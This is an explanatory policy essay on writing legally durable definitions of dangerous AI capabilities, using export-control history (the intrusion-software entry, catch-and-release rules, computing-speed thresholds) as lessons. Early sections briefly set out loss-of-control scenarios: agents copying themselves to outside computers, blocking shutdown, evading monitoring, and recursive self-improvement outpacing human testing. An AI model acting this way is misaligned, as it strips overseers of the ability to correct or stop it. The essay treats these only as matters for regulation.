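# Writing legally durable definitions of dangerous AI capabilities: autonomy, self-improvement and the lessons of export control

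## What makes a legal definition of a technology durable?

A legal definition is the passage of a statute or regulation that sets the meaning of one of its terms. Congress first enacted a definition of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018, in that year's defence authorisation act, and legislatures and international bodies have written scores of others. Most describe AI in general. Lawmakers now want definitions that single out the AI systems, or the uses of them, that could do severe harm, without putting duties on everyone else who makes software. These are harder to write. Such a definition is durable if it still picks out the right systems years later, when the technology has changed and the firms it covers have had time to look for gaps.

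### The harms in view

The newer definitions respond to two harms. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Developers already run AI systems as agents, giving them a goal, software tools and login credentials and letting them carry out long chains of steps without anyone approving each one. An agent that copied itself to outside computers or blocked an attempt to stop it would be out of control, even if it had no hostile aim. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Weitzel's 2025 article in the *Wayne Law Review*, distinguishes AI that harms people on purpose from AI that harms them as a by-product of some other instruction. A definition based on a system's intent would miss the by-product cases.

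The other harm comes from automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test other AI systems. If each generation builds a better successor with little or no human work, the result is a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The danger is largely that the loop could produce models faster than people can test them and find their faults, leaving them dependent on unchecked systems built by other unchecked systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over such a loop if nothing constrains it (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The worry dates to 1966, when the computer scientist Irving John Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was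 docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Both harms closely resemble ordinary work. A program that fixes bugs overnight runs unsupervised, and a script that tries a thousand settings for a neural network and keeps the best one automates a small piece of AI research. Any definition has to separate these from the dangerous cases, and the 2025 and 2026 bills on loss of control try to do this with quite different wording.

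### What a definition does in a statute

If a rule requires developers to report dangerous incidents, nobody knows who must report or what they must report until the law defines "developer" and "dangerous incident".

A definition first settles who has duties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 official and policy documents and found that most of them blur the line between an AI model (roughly, the trained network) and an AI system (the product around it). The European Union's AI Act nonetheless gives separate duties to the firms that provide models and the firms that provide systems. The distinction also mattered in a Chinese case over an application named AlienChat. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and did not blame the underlying model, because components the developers had added led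 it to produce the material.

A definition also determines when a legal duty begins. Drafters can set that moment during training, at release, or when a measured quantity passes some level. A model might escape its developer's computers before it goes on sale, so a definition that covered only products on the market would start too late to address loss of control.

The definition also limits what the state can punish. Under US export law, a person who wilfully ships a listed item without a licence faces up to 20 years in prison, so lawyers fight over single words in the definition.

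A single word can greatly change what a definition covers. *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, reprints the 2018 defence definition. Its first part covers any artificial system that works in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", *or* that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Because of the "or", a system under constant human supervision still qualifies if it learns. If the word were "and", most of the machine learning that people supervise closely would fall outside that part.

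### A label is not a definition

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. In the AI industry, as Giella notes, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a reader could easily think the government had begun to regulate something new.

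For its own purposes, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already gives "artificial intelligence". That section, in the official text on govinfo, covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people set. An email spam filter fits this definition, so it counts as Super Intelligence under the order, but the order doesn't change its maker's legal duties.

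The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), also reads the order to mean that federal law covers the same technologies as before unless Congress amends the statutes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, written the day after the signing, points out that companies must now handle two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. California's governor responded with an order keeping "artificial intelligence" in state documents. By early December, Giella found, several federal agencies were using both terms, sometimes on one page.

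The order could still lead to a change in the law, because it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose statutory language defining "Super Intelligence", along with possible changes to the existing definition of AI. If Congress enacted such language, the term would have a legal meaning, and somebody would have to decide which systems it covered. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will keep the older term except for models close to or past the "high bar" of superintelligence. That exception would also need a definition, with some way to tell which models qualify.

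### Over-breadth and under-breadth

A definition is too broad when it covers things the lawmaker did not mean to include, and too narrow when it misses things the lawmaker did mean to include. Weitzel collected one hundred definitions of AI from the laws, strategies and agreements of 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI or, in the abstract's example, a sundial. Another third did not define AI at all.

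A calculator meets the definition because it is a machine, a person gives it an objective, and it produces an output on which the person acts. Each phrase of the definition looks sensible alone, but together they describe most household electronics.

A definition that is too narrow attracts less notice than one that is too broad, because people rarely complain about a law that does not apply to them. A law that covered only neural networks would miss a dangerous system built on some other method. A definition can also cover the wrong layer of a product. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that those remedies applied to the service, while the data may have remained in the underlying model.

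A legal definition can be both too broad and too narrow. A statute that regulated "any AI system that operates without human oversight", for example, would cover a robot vacuum cleaner. It might not cover a powerful agent with access to a company's servers if the company had assigned an employee to glance at the agent's logs once a day.

How over-broad a legal definition can safely be depends on the consequences of being covered. Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2018 defence definition, concludes that its drafters chose to be comprehensive rather than precise. This did little harm because the definition was used to coordinate a huge department and justify its budgets, where wrongly including a calculator hurts no one. The same words would be a serious problem if attached to a criminal penalty. Cavello and colleagues found that legislative staff do reuse definitions wholesale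 in laws with very different goals, with little awareness of the assumptions behind them. Weitzel therefore doubts that a single definition of AI can serve every field, and offers legislators a framework for deciding when to err towards covering too much and when towards too little.

### Four tests

Over-breadth and under-breadth describe a definition on the day it takes effect. Durability is a longer examination, and four tests cover most of it.

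A durable definition must still fit as the technology changes. The definition that the naming order borrowed descends from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019, and it lists the outputs of AI at the time: predictions, recommendations and decisions. After the arrival of ChatGPT and image generators, which produce content, the OECD revised its wording to make sure it covered them, but the US statute still has the old list. A court might well accept that a chatbot's essay is a long string of predicted words, but the question arises only because the drafters listed the outputs they knew. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill, instead covered automated systems according to the decisions they affect, and Cavello and colleagues note that it needed no change to cover generative AI.

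A firm must also be able to tell in advance whether the law covers it, and numerical thresholds are best for this. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, which a platform can count. This is a proxy threshold, a measurable stand-in for what the lawmaker cares about. For AI, the usual proxies are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), training cost and the developer's revenue. A capability definition depends directly on what a system can do, which a developer may not learn until it has trained and tested the model, or until a customer discovers it.

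Evasion is the third concern. If a law applies only above a given amount of training compute, a developer can stop just short of it and have nearly the same model. Firms can also dispute which parts of a product the law covers. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition service on up to three billion images, told regulators that its matching algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. The company went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the argument may not have helped the company, but any definition that depends on the parts of a product leaves room for it.

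Finally, the definition must survive in court. American judges can strike down a penal law if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves enforcers to decide that case by case. They can also find that an agency has stretched a term further than Congress allowed. That second risk grew in 2024, when the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court accepted that a statute may expressly delegate to an agency the power to define a term, but Congress can no longer count on judges to treat silence or unclear wording as a delegation. The handbook's introduction therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

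The tests conflict with one another. An exact number gives firms clear notice and gives judges little reason to strike it down, but it soon goes out of date and is easy to get around. A broad phrase such as "capable of evading human control" may fit systems that do not exist yet, but it leaves today's developers, and perhaps a judge, unsure what it means.

### How a control list works

Export control is a natural comparison because it has struggled with this trade-off for decades. Governments require a licence to export certain goods, software and technical knowledge, and they have had to describe these in words that customs officers, engineers and prosecutors can all apply. They do this mainly through published control lists, which give a technical description of each item that needs a licence. Many entries on the US list, the Commerce Control List, come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a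 voluntary agreement among about 40 states that maintains common lists of arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Other groups of states agree on entries for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology.

Entry 1C216, a nuclear-related control, has all the usual parts. The code places the item in a category (1, special materials) and a product group (C, materials as opposed to equipment or software). The entry then names the item, maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in rockets and in the spinning tubes of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The technical parameter is that the steel must be "capable of" a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20°C. A technical note explains that "capable of" covers steel both before and after heat treatment, so an exporter cannot avoid the entry by shipping the metal soft and letting the buyer harden it. Another note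 contains a carve-out, or written exception, for pieces that measure 75 millimetres or less in every dimension. The last part is the licence requirement, which gives the reasons for control. The exporter checks these against a chart of countries to see whether a shipment to that destination needs a licence, and then checks whether any general exception applies.

Even if an item is on no control list, a government can use a catch-all control to require an export licence because of the item's intended use, its buyer, or a notice that officials have sent to the exporter.

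The steel entry does well on most of the four tests. The top speed of a thin spinning tube rises with the square root of its material's strength-to-density ratio, and a faster centrifuge separates uranium better. A supplier who weakened the steel to get under the limit would therefore make it less useful for centrifuges. A laboratory can measure the strength before shipment, and a court would find little vagueness in the number. The entry is weaker on fit, because centrifuge builders can also use carbon fibre, which needs its own entry on the list.

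For AI, no known formula connects a quantity that a developer can measure to the chance that a model escapes control. The soft-steel problem also applies to AI, because a buyer can further train a model that seems harmless, and drafters must decide whether "capable of" includes what the model could do afterwards. Export control has already had this sort of trouble with software. In 2013 the Wassenaar states added an entry on "intrusion software", describing it by what it does to a computer's defences, and the controls built on that description covered the everyday work of people who find and repair security flaws.

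## Why did the export control on "intrusion software" catch security researchers, and did the repair work?

Export officials wrote the "intrusion software" entry to slow the trade in spyware. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that in 2013 researchers found evidence that governments in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, among others, were using FinFisher, a surveillance program from Gamma International. FinFisher can copy a phone's contacts, messages and photos, follow its location and record its calls. Gamma denied at the time that the products were FinFisher. The Italian company Hacking Team sold a similar product, and the Ethiopian government used both against journalists and opposition members abroad.

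The Wassenaar lists had no entry written for such tools. Britain and France negotiated one, and the member states adopted it in December 2013, together with a separate entry for equipment that searches the traffic of national internet networks.

### The definition and its two steps

The 2013 wording appears in full in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a proposed rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export licensing. To count as intrusion software, a program must meet both of these conditions:

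- Someone "specially designed" or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protective countermeasures of a computer or network-capable device.
- It extracts data or changes system or user data, or else it modifies the "standard execution path" of another program so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

Technical notes explain the terms. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the computer, and address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which shuffles programs in memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. The standard execution path is the order of steps a program's author wrote. An attacker who exploits a flaw makes the program leave that path and run the attacker's code.

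Software must meet both conditions, which narrows the definition considerably. A backup program copies data off a computer but isn't designed to hide from antivirus software, whereas FinFisher does both. A further note excludes debuggers, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and software that owners install to track lost equipment.

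The entry controls equipment and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but exporting intrusion software itself needs no licence. In export law, "technology" means information, such as designs and instructions. With a FinFisher-type product, the program hidden on the victim's phone is the intrusion software, and the console from which a police officer sends it out and reads the results needs a licence.

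The drafters had a sensible reason for controlling malware indirectly. According to *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014), a critique by three computer security researchers, they worried that a control on malware itself would stop researchers from exchanging samples. The three researchers share that worry. A direct control would also have treated anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone as an exporter.

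### A debugger, a testing tool and an email

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program, look inside it and change what it does next. That change modifies the execution path, so the definition could cover debuggers. The drafters foresaw this, since they exempted debuggers by name. Bratus and colleagues argue that the exemption doesn't help enough, because it lists finished products while the definition describes elementary operations that programmers combine in endless ways. Every debugger contains a small module that diverts the program under examination. The module is exempt as part of a complete debugger, but if a developer ships it alone, without a user interface, a judge might decide that it isn't a debugger. The paper's main example is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts Windows functions by rewriting their code in memory. Developers use it to extend and repair software,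 and malware authors use it too.

This argument gives too little attention to the first condition. A library that rewrites functions doesn't hide from antivirus software or defeat a protection merely by rewriting them. Bratus and colleagues reply with the case of an engineer who must repair a server without switching it off. The repair tool has to scan memory to find where ASLR has put the code, so it "defeats" ASLR in the plain sense of the word. Lawyers could argue either way about whether anyone "specially designed" the tool to do so. Ordinary debuggers were therefore safe, but the makers of their parts couldn't be sure that their own products were.

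The control covered penetration testing tools much more clearly. Companies hire testers to break into their own networks and report how they did it. The tester's software launches real exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), gets them past antivirus software and stays connected to each computer it has entered. Those exploits are intrusion software, the product that launches them is specially designed to deliver and communicate with them, and no exception applies. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the entries include "network penetration testing products". Technically, the tester's tool does much the same thing as FinFisher. The network's owner has consented to the test, but the 2013 wording did not take consent into account.

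Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in an industrial controller made by a German company and emails the company. If the email reports only that a certain message crashes the device, it gives no instructions for building anything. But manufacturers often want proof, so the researcher explains how to turn the crash into control of the device and attaches a working exploit. The exploit may be intrusion software, which is not itself on the control list. But the list does cover information for developing intrusion software, which is what the explanation contains, and the exceptions don't apply to it because they cover only certain kinds of program. The Bureau's 2015 notice described this category of information as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

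American export rules don't apply to published information, so the researcher could post the whole explanation on a public website without a licence, but would need one to send it to the manufacturer in confidence. This was perverse, because good practice is to tell the manufacturer first, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals hear of it. Even showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same American office can count as an export.

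Bratus and colleagues are most persuasive on tools that write exploits automatically. Large programs contain far more bugs than anyone can fix at once, most of them harmless, and a working exploit proves that a particular bug matters. Under the two-step structure, a person may freely export an exploit written by hand but needs a licence to export software that writes exploits. They argue that all software engineering advances through automation, so controlling the tools for making something will slow research even if the thing itself is not controlled. The same reasoning would apply to a statute that regulated software for building AI models but not the models themselves.

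### What supporters of the wording could answer

The entry can reasonably be read narrowly. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, a history of the dispute written for Lawfare, notes that by one interpretation the control targeted only a limited subset of exploit-related items, namely the toolkits that companies sell to police and intelligence services. An export control also requires sellers to get permission rather than banning sales, and a government can give that permission to every honest security firm.

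*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), makes the broader case for listing these tools. Writing an entry forces states to agree on which tools are most dangerous and to describe them technically. Licence applications leave a record of who sells what to whom, and a government can prosecute a company that sells without permission.

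These are good reasons to have an entry, but they give weaker support for its particular wording. Nothing in the text required officials to choose the narrow reading, and the American officials who first tried to apply the entry chose a wide one.

### The American proposal of May 2015

The Bureau published its proposal on 20 May 2015 and took comments until 20 July. Exporters would need a licence to send the tools anywhere except Canada. Almost no licence exceptions would apply, apart from some for US government purposes. The Bureau also planned to remove the tools from the general exception for encryption products, which companies already used to export many testing products, though it expected to issue broad licences to make up for this.

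Officials would look favourably on sales to most subsidiaries of American companies, to certain commercial partners in friendly countries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would presume against licensing anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. "Supported" is loose, because a testing tool that lets its user load a new exploit arguably supports zero-days.

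The Bureau admitted in its notice that the "impact of this rule is unknown to BIS". One of its questions to the public was whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

The Bureau received almost 300 comments, many of which objected that the entries were too broad and misdescribed the items that governments wanted to control. Others complained of a heavy licensing burden on transactions that help security, and many warned that the control on technology could cripple research. According to Hinck, the security companies Symantec and FireEye argued that the definition covered ordinary protective products, because these also "hook" into a system and alter its code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the Bureau's published answers to common questions added to the confusion.

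The damage came partly from the Bureau's choices and partly from the Wassenaar text. The Bureau could have kept the old exceptions or added one for research. But the definition and the control on technology for developing intrusion software were in the Wassenaar text, which no American rule could change. The Bureau eventually went back to Wassenaar instead of amending its proposal.

In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls altogether. That December the American delegation, which now included technical experts from the security community, could not persuade the other 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement even to narrow the language. The members agreed to changes in December 2017.

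### What changed in 2017

| Part of the control | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | For "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
| Software updates | No exclusion | Excluded if the update runs only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and leaves behind no intrusion software or listed tool |
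| Technology | No exclusion | Excluded for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |
| Definition of intrusion software | As quoted above | Unchanged |

The Ohio researcher benefits most from the new text, which excludes "vulnerability disclosure". This means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The email to the German manufacturer qualifies. The new text also excludes "cyber incident response", which covers exchanging necessary information while cleaning up after an attack. Unlike the 2013 exceptions, both exclusions depend on why someone is sharing information and with whom.

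The word "responsible" limits both definitions. Researchers often discuss flaws with other researchers who have no power to fix them, or teach exploitation techniques to a closed class. When the Bureau invited comments on its later rule, some commenters argued on these grounds that the definitions were too narrow, and one wanted them to cover information that helps to prevent incidents. The Bureau declined to amend them in its final rule of 26 May 2022 (on govinfo). It replied that much of what the commenters described, such as explaining attackers' techniques or naming products that contain flaws, had never needed a licence, and it promised to clarify this in published guidance. The Bureau may well be right, but a researcher with a doubtful case must rely on guidance that it can revise.

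The new wording helped penetration testers less. The old terms, "operation" and "communication", could describe almost any contact between a product and an exploit. The new term, "command and control", is narrower and means directing compromised machines remotely. Professional testing suites also do this, because testers have to imitate real attackers, so the definition still doesn't distinguish these suites from attackers' tools.

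The negotiators kept the word "generation", so the control still covers tools that write exploits automatically. The exclusion for disclosure applies to technology but not to software, so a firm could freely explain a flaw to the manufacturer but might still need a licence or an exception to export the program that found it.

Katie Moussouris, a security professional who advised the American delegation, praised the changes for fixing the problems that the industry had raised. Hinck was less sure, noting that the definition of intrusion software was as broad as before and might still cover legitimate tools not used for disclosure or incident response.

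### The American rule and its licence exception

The United States took almost four more years to act. The Federal Register published an interim rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), on 21 October 2021. The Bureau postponed the rule's start from 19 January to 7 March 2022, and the final version followed in May, more than eight years after the Wassenaar states agreed to the control.

The rule adopts the 2017 wording and adds an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets exporters ship the listed items to most of the world without applying for a licence. The exceptions to this exception are intricate. ACE does not cover:

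- any export to a short list of embargoed countries
- most exports to government users in several groups of countries that raise security concerns
- exports to private users in a smaller set of those countries, unless the user is, for example, a bank, an insurer, a hospital or an American subsidiary, or the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

Whatever the destination, an exporter also can't use ACE while knowing, or having reason to know, that the buyer will use the item "to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or information systems" without the owner's authorisation. This condition separates a penetration test from spyware. It belongs in the licence exception because consent is a fact about how someone uses a tool, and examining the code wouldn't reveal it. Drafters who want to regulate AI systems that evade monitoring will meet the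 same difficulty, because developers provoke that behaviour in tests with the system owner's agreement.

Lawyers and officials disagreed about how much relief ACE gave. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of transactions. The Bureau expected about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries to qualify for it and only 50 to need a licence application. It expected another 120 applications under existing entries that the rule also changed, and put the paperwork cost of all 170 at $2,520 a year, based on 29.6 minutes per form at $30 an hour. That leaves out the time a company spends working out whether it needs the form, which is the expensive part of complying with a complicated rule. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but nobody offered a better one.

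The forecast of 50 is rough because there were no shipments under the new entries to count. The Bureau instead started from total US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services and applied assumed percentages. The drop in comments, from almost 300 in 2015 to 12 on the 2021 rule, is better evidence that the repair met the main objections, though some earlier critics may have stayed silent because they were tired.

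The comments did expose faults in the drafting. Several people found the double negatives in ACE confusing, so the Bureau reorganised the paragraphs. It replaced the definition of "government end user", which commenters had found vague, with a detailed list. It also found that one of its sentences allowed more exports to police and courts than it had intended. A company warned that checking whether each foreign collaborator worked for a government would discourage work with freelance bug hunters. The Bureau accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, and kept the requirement.

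The 2022 rule also closed a loophole. A hacking tool that contains certain encryption functions falls under the encryption entries, which have their own, more generous exception. An exporter could have added encryption to a listed tool and shipped it under that exception to a buyer who planned to break into other people's computers. The 2022 rule added the same condition about unauthorised use to the encryption exception for these kinds of tool.

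### Did the control reduce the spyware trade?

The entry was too broad, and Human Rights Watch judges that it has also had a limited ability to stop the sales it was meant to stop, because Wassenaar decisions are not binding and each government decides whether and how to enforce them.

Licence records are the obvious test of the control, but governments are reluctant to release them. Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 EU member states and found that they routinely export surveillance technology to countries with well-documented human rights abuses. According to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026), Bulgaria's licences covered "intrusion software" among other tools, and its exports went to authorities in more than 20 countries, including Azerbaijan, Vietnam and Uganda. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain declined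 to share their data. Bromley and Maletta want states to agree on minimum standards for publishing licence figures.

In the Bulgarian case the definition worked. It covered the product, so the seller had to ask for permission to export, and a government official said yes. Better wording would not have changed the outcome, because a definition only determines who must ask. The Wassenaar entry left the decision to governments, which had very different views about whom they were willing to arm.

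The definition has gaps. SIPRI has examined spyware sold as a service, where the program stays on a cloud server and the customer never downloads it. Export control developed around goods and files that move from one country to another, and in this case nothing clearly crosses a border. Bromley and Maletta recommend that the EU find out whether companies sell spyware this way and how member states treat it. In 2021 the EU also added a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance tools, using a definition centred on their potential for harm.

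The entry was both too broad and too narrow. It threatened people who tell manufacturers about security flaws, yet a spyware company could still sell through a willing government or perhaps from a server.

### Two other ways to describe an item

The phrase "specially designed" appears throughout the control lists, including in both steps of the intrusion software entry, but Wassenaar does not define it. A seller could read it as "made only for the listed use", and a prosecutor could read it as "adapted for it in some way". On 16 April 2013, a few months before the Wassenaar states agreed on the intrusion entry, the Bureau published a definition for American purposes, which exporters call "catch and release". It took effect that October.

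At the catch stage, an item counts as specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that a list entry describes. So does any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item, even a bolt made for a fighter aircraft.

Parts, components, accessories, attachments and software can then be exempted in six ways. Fasteners, springs, wire and similar small hardware are exempt whatever their shape. A part is exempt if it does the same job, equally well and in an equivalent form, as one used in an unlisted product that is already in production. A part is also exempt if its maker developed it for both listed and unlisted products, or for general use with no particular product in mind. A maker who relies on its intent must prove it with documents from the time of development.

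This resembles the 2013 intrusion software definition, which also started broad and then made exceptions. Those exceptions named kinds of product that existed in 2013, and a new kind of security tool could be exempted only if 41 governments amended the list. The "specially designed" releases are better because most of them state a condition that any new part can meet, so they need no amendment when someone invents one. They also give exporters fair notice, because drawings, production histories and dated records usually show whether a release applies.

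Applying the method to AI would require care. The release for general-purpose items makes sense for a pump that fits both tractors and military trucks, but the most capable AI models are general-purpose almost by definition, so a similar release would exempt nearly all of them from the control.

In January 2020 the Bureau went to the opposite extreme. It put a licence requirement, for every destination except Canada, on software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a type of network then standard for recognising images) to analyse satellite and other geospatial imagery automatically. The software must also do all of the following:

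- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples
- reduce variation in the positive examples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on the examples to detect the object
- use the trained network to find the object in imagery by matching rotational patterns.

A definition like this would not threaten security researchers, because hardly anyone could fall under it by accident and an engineer could check a product against its four items in an afternoon.

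The same precision makes the control easy to avoid. It applies only if every element is present, so a developer can escape it by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands. Using a transformer, the design behind today's language models, also escapes it, and researchers soon adapted transformers to images. Neither change makes the software less useful to a foreign army. By contrast, a supplier who weakened steel to escape the limit in the steel entry would also make it unsuitable for centrifuges.

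The Bureau placed the control in a series of entries that lapse after a year unless it renews them, which limits the harm from a definition that becomes outdated. In June 2026, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's newest models by sending the company a letter that cited the department's powers over emerging technologies under a 2018 export control act, the Miami Herald reported.

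## What happened when export controls relied on numbers?

Drafters can avoid a dispute like the one over "intrusion software" by choosing a quantity and setting a limit, as the steel entry does. American officials did this for computers, for encryption and, since 2022, for AI chips. They wanted to slow foreign weapons design, keep foreign messages readable and hold back China's AI industry, and they used computing speed and key length as proxies for those aims.

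### The limit on computers

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated this rating, called composite theoretical performance, from a machine's design, so a manufacturer could know it before building the machine. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Exporting any of these would have required a licence under the 1992 limit.

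The government kept raising the limit to prevent this. From 1996 it sorted countries into tiers, and the later figures below apply to the tier that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Computers needing a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Above 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | Above 1,500 |
| 1996 | Above 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | Above 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
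| August 2000 | Above 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | Above 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | Above 190,000 |

The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, added the August 2000 figure to the regulations in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The rule attributed the increase to "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry".

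Congress was uneasy about the pace of these increases, and a 1997 law required the President to justify each one in a report. The report had to cover whether foreign suppliers already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The government's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked the reports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 increase "not adequately justified".

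GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 to the export limit on computer performance, which together had raised it nearly a thousandfold. To justify the increase to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the President's report named ten companies that would be selling servers of about that speed, each with 32 Intel Itanium processors, by early 2002. The auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and senior Commerce officials said the department lacked the resources for its own study.

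The auditors also found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The Energy Department had concluded in 2001 that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers, and the new limit was nineteen times that level. Defense officials told the auditors that they had based the limit on the market and on what they believed the government could control, not on military uses.

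No other number seems likely to have worked better. A limit of 10,000 MTOPS would have covered many desktop computers by 2004, while raising the limit to keep up with the market allowed exports of machines that weapons designers could use. By then, ordinary computers were powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a limit on speed can't distinguish between buyers of the same machine.

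The State Department thought the control had already failed because a buyer could link cheap computers into a cluster. GAO replied by citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which found that a cluster did not match a single large machine, and noted that home-built clusters were difficult to run. Later events favored the State Department's view. Within five years, Chinese clusters of ordinary parts had made the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and the Bureau was citing them as a reason to relax the limit again.

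### A new formula in 2006

Composite theoretical performance had a second defect, which raising the limit could not fix. According to the Bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors by then did in bulk for sound and video, so it could overstate a machine's scientific ability by a factor of two. The formula also underrated vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which the government considered more important for national security.

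The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. The Wassenaar states set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of operations per second after weighting. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

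This was a better measure, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had compared several possible levels without documenting how they arrived at 0.75. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them could go to countries such as China and Russia with no licence or conditions. The Defense Department answered that a full list of military uses was impractical and that computers become obsolete in three to six years. GAO replied that a machine too old for the United States might still help another country's weapons programme, which seems right.

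The limit soon needed raising again. The Wassenaar states agreed to one increase in December 2009, but the President's report on it did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to the Bureau's rule. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) put another increase into effect. By the end of 2021 the limit was 29 WT, and large servers for banks and hospitals were approaching it. The states chose 70 WT, expecting it to allow "a few years' growth", according to the Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The new limit, 93 times the 2006 one, took effect in the United States in March 2023, fifteen months after the agreement.

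Some outdated numbers also stayed in the rules. In 2006 the Bureau found that it had repeatedly overlooked a 500 MTOPS threshold in a passage on how long officials could take to process an application. It kept another provision that started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from 1985, and converted the figure to 0.00001 WT. When the Commerce Secretary reported to Congress on the 70 WT limit in 2023, the provision of the 1997 law requiring the report still referred to composite theoretical performance, a measure the regulations had dropped in 2006.

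### Key length and encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a string of bits, can read it. An attacker with no better method has to try possible keys one by one, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Officials cared about whether American intelligence agencies could read an intercepted message, and key length therefore came much closer to measuring that than MTOPS did.

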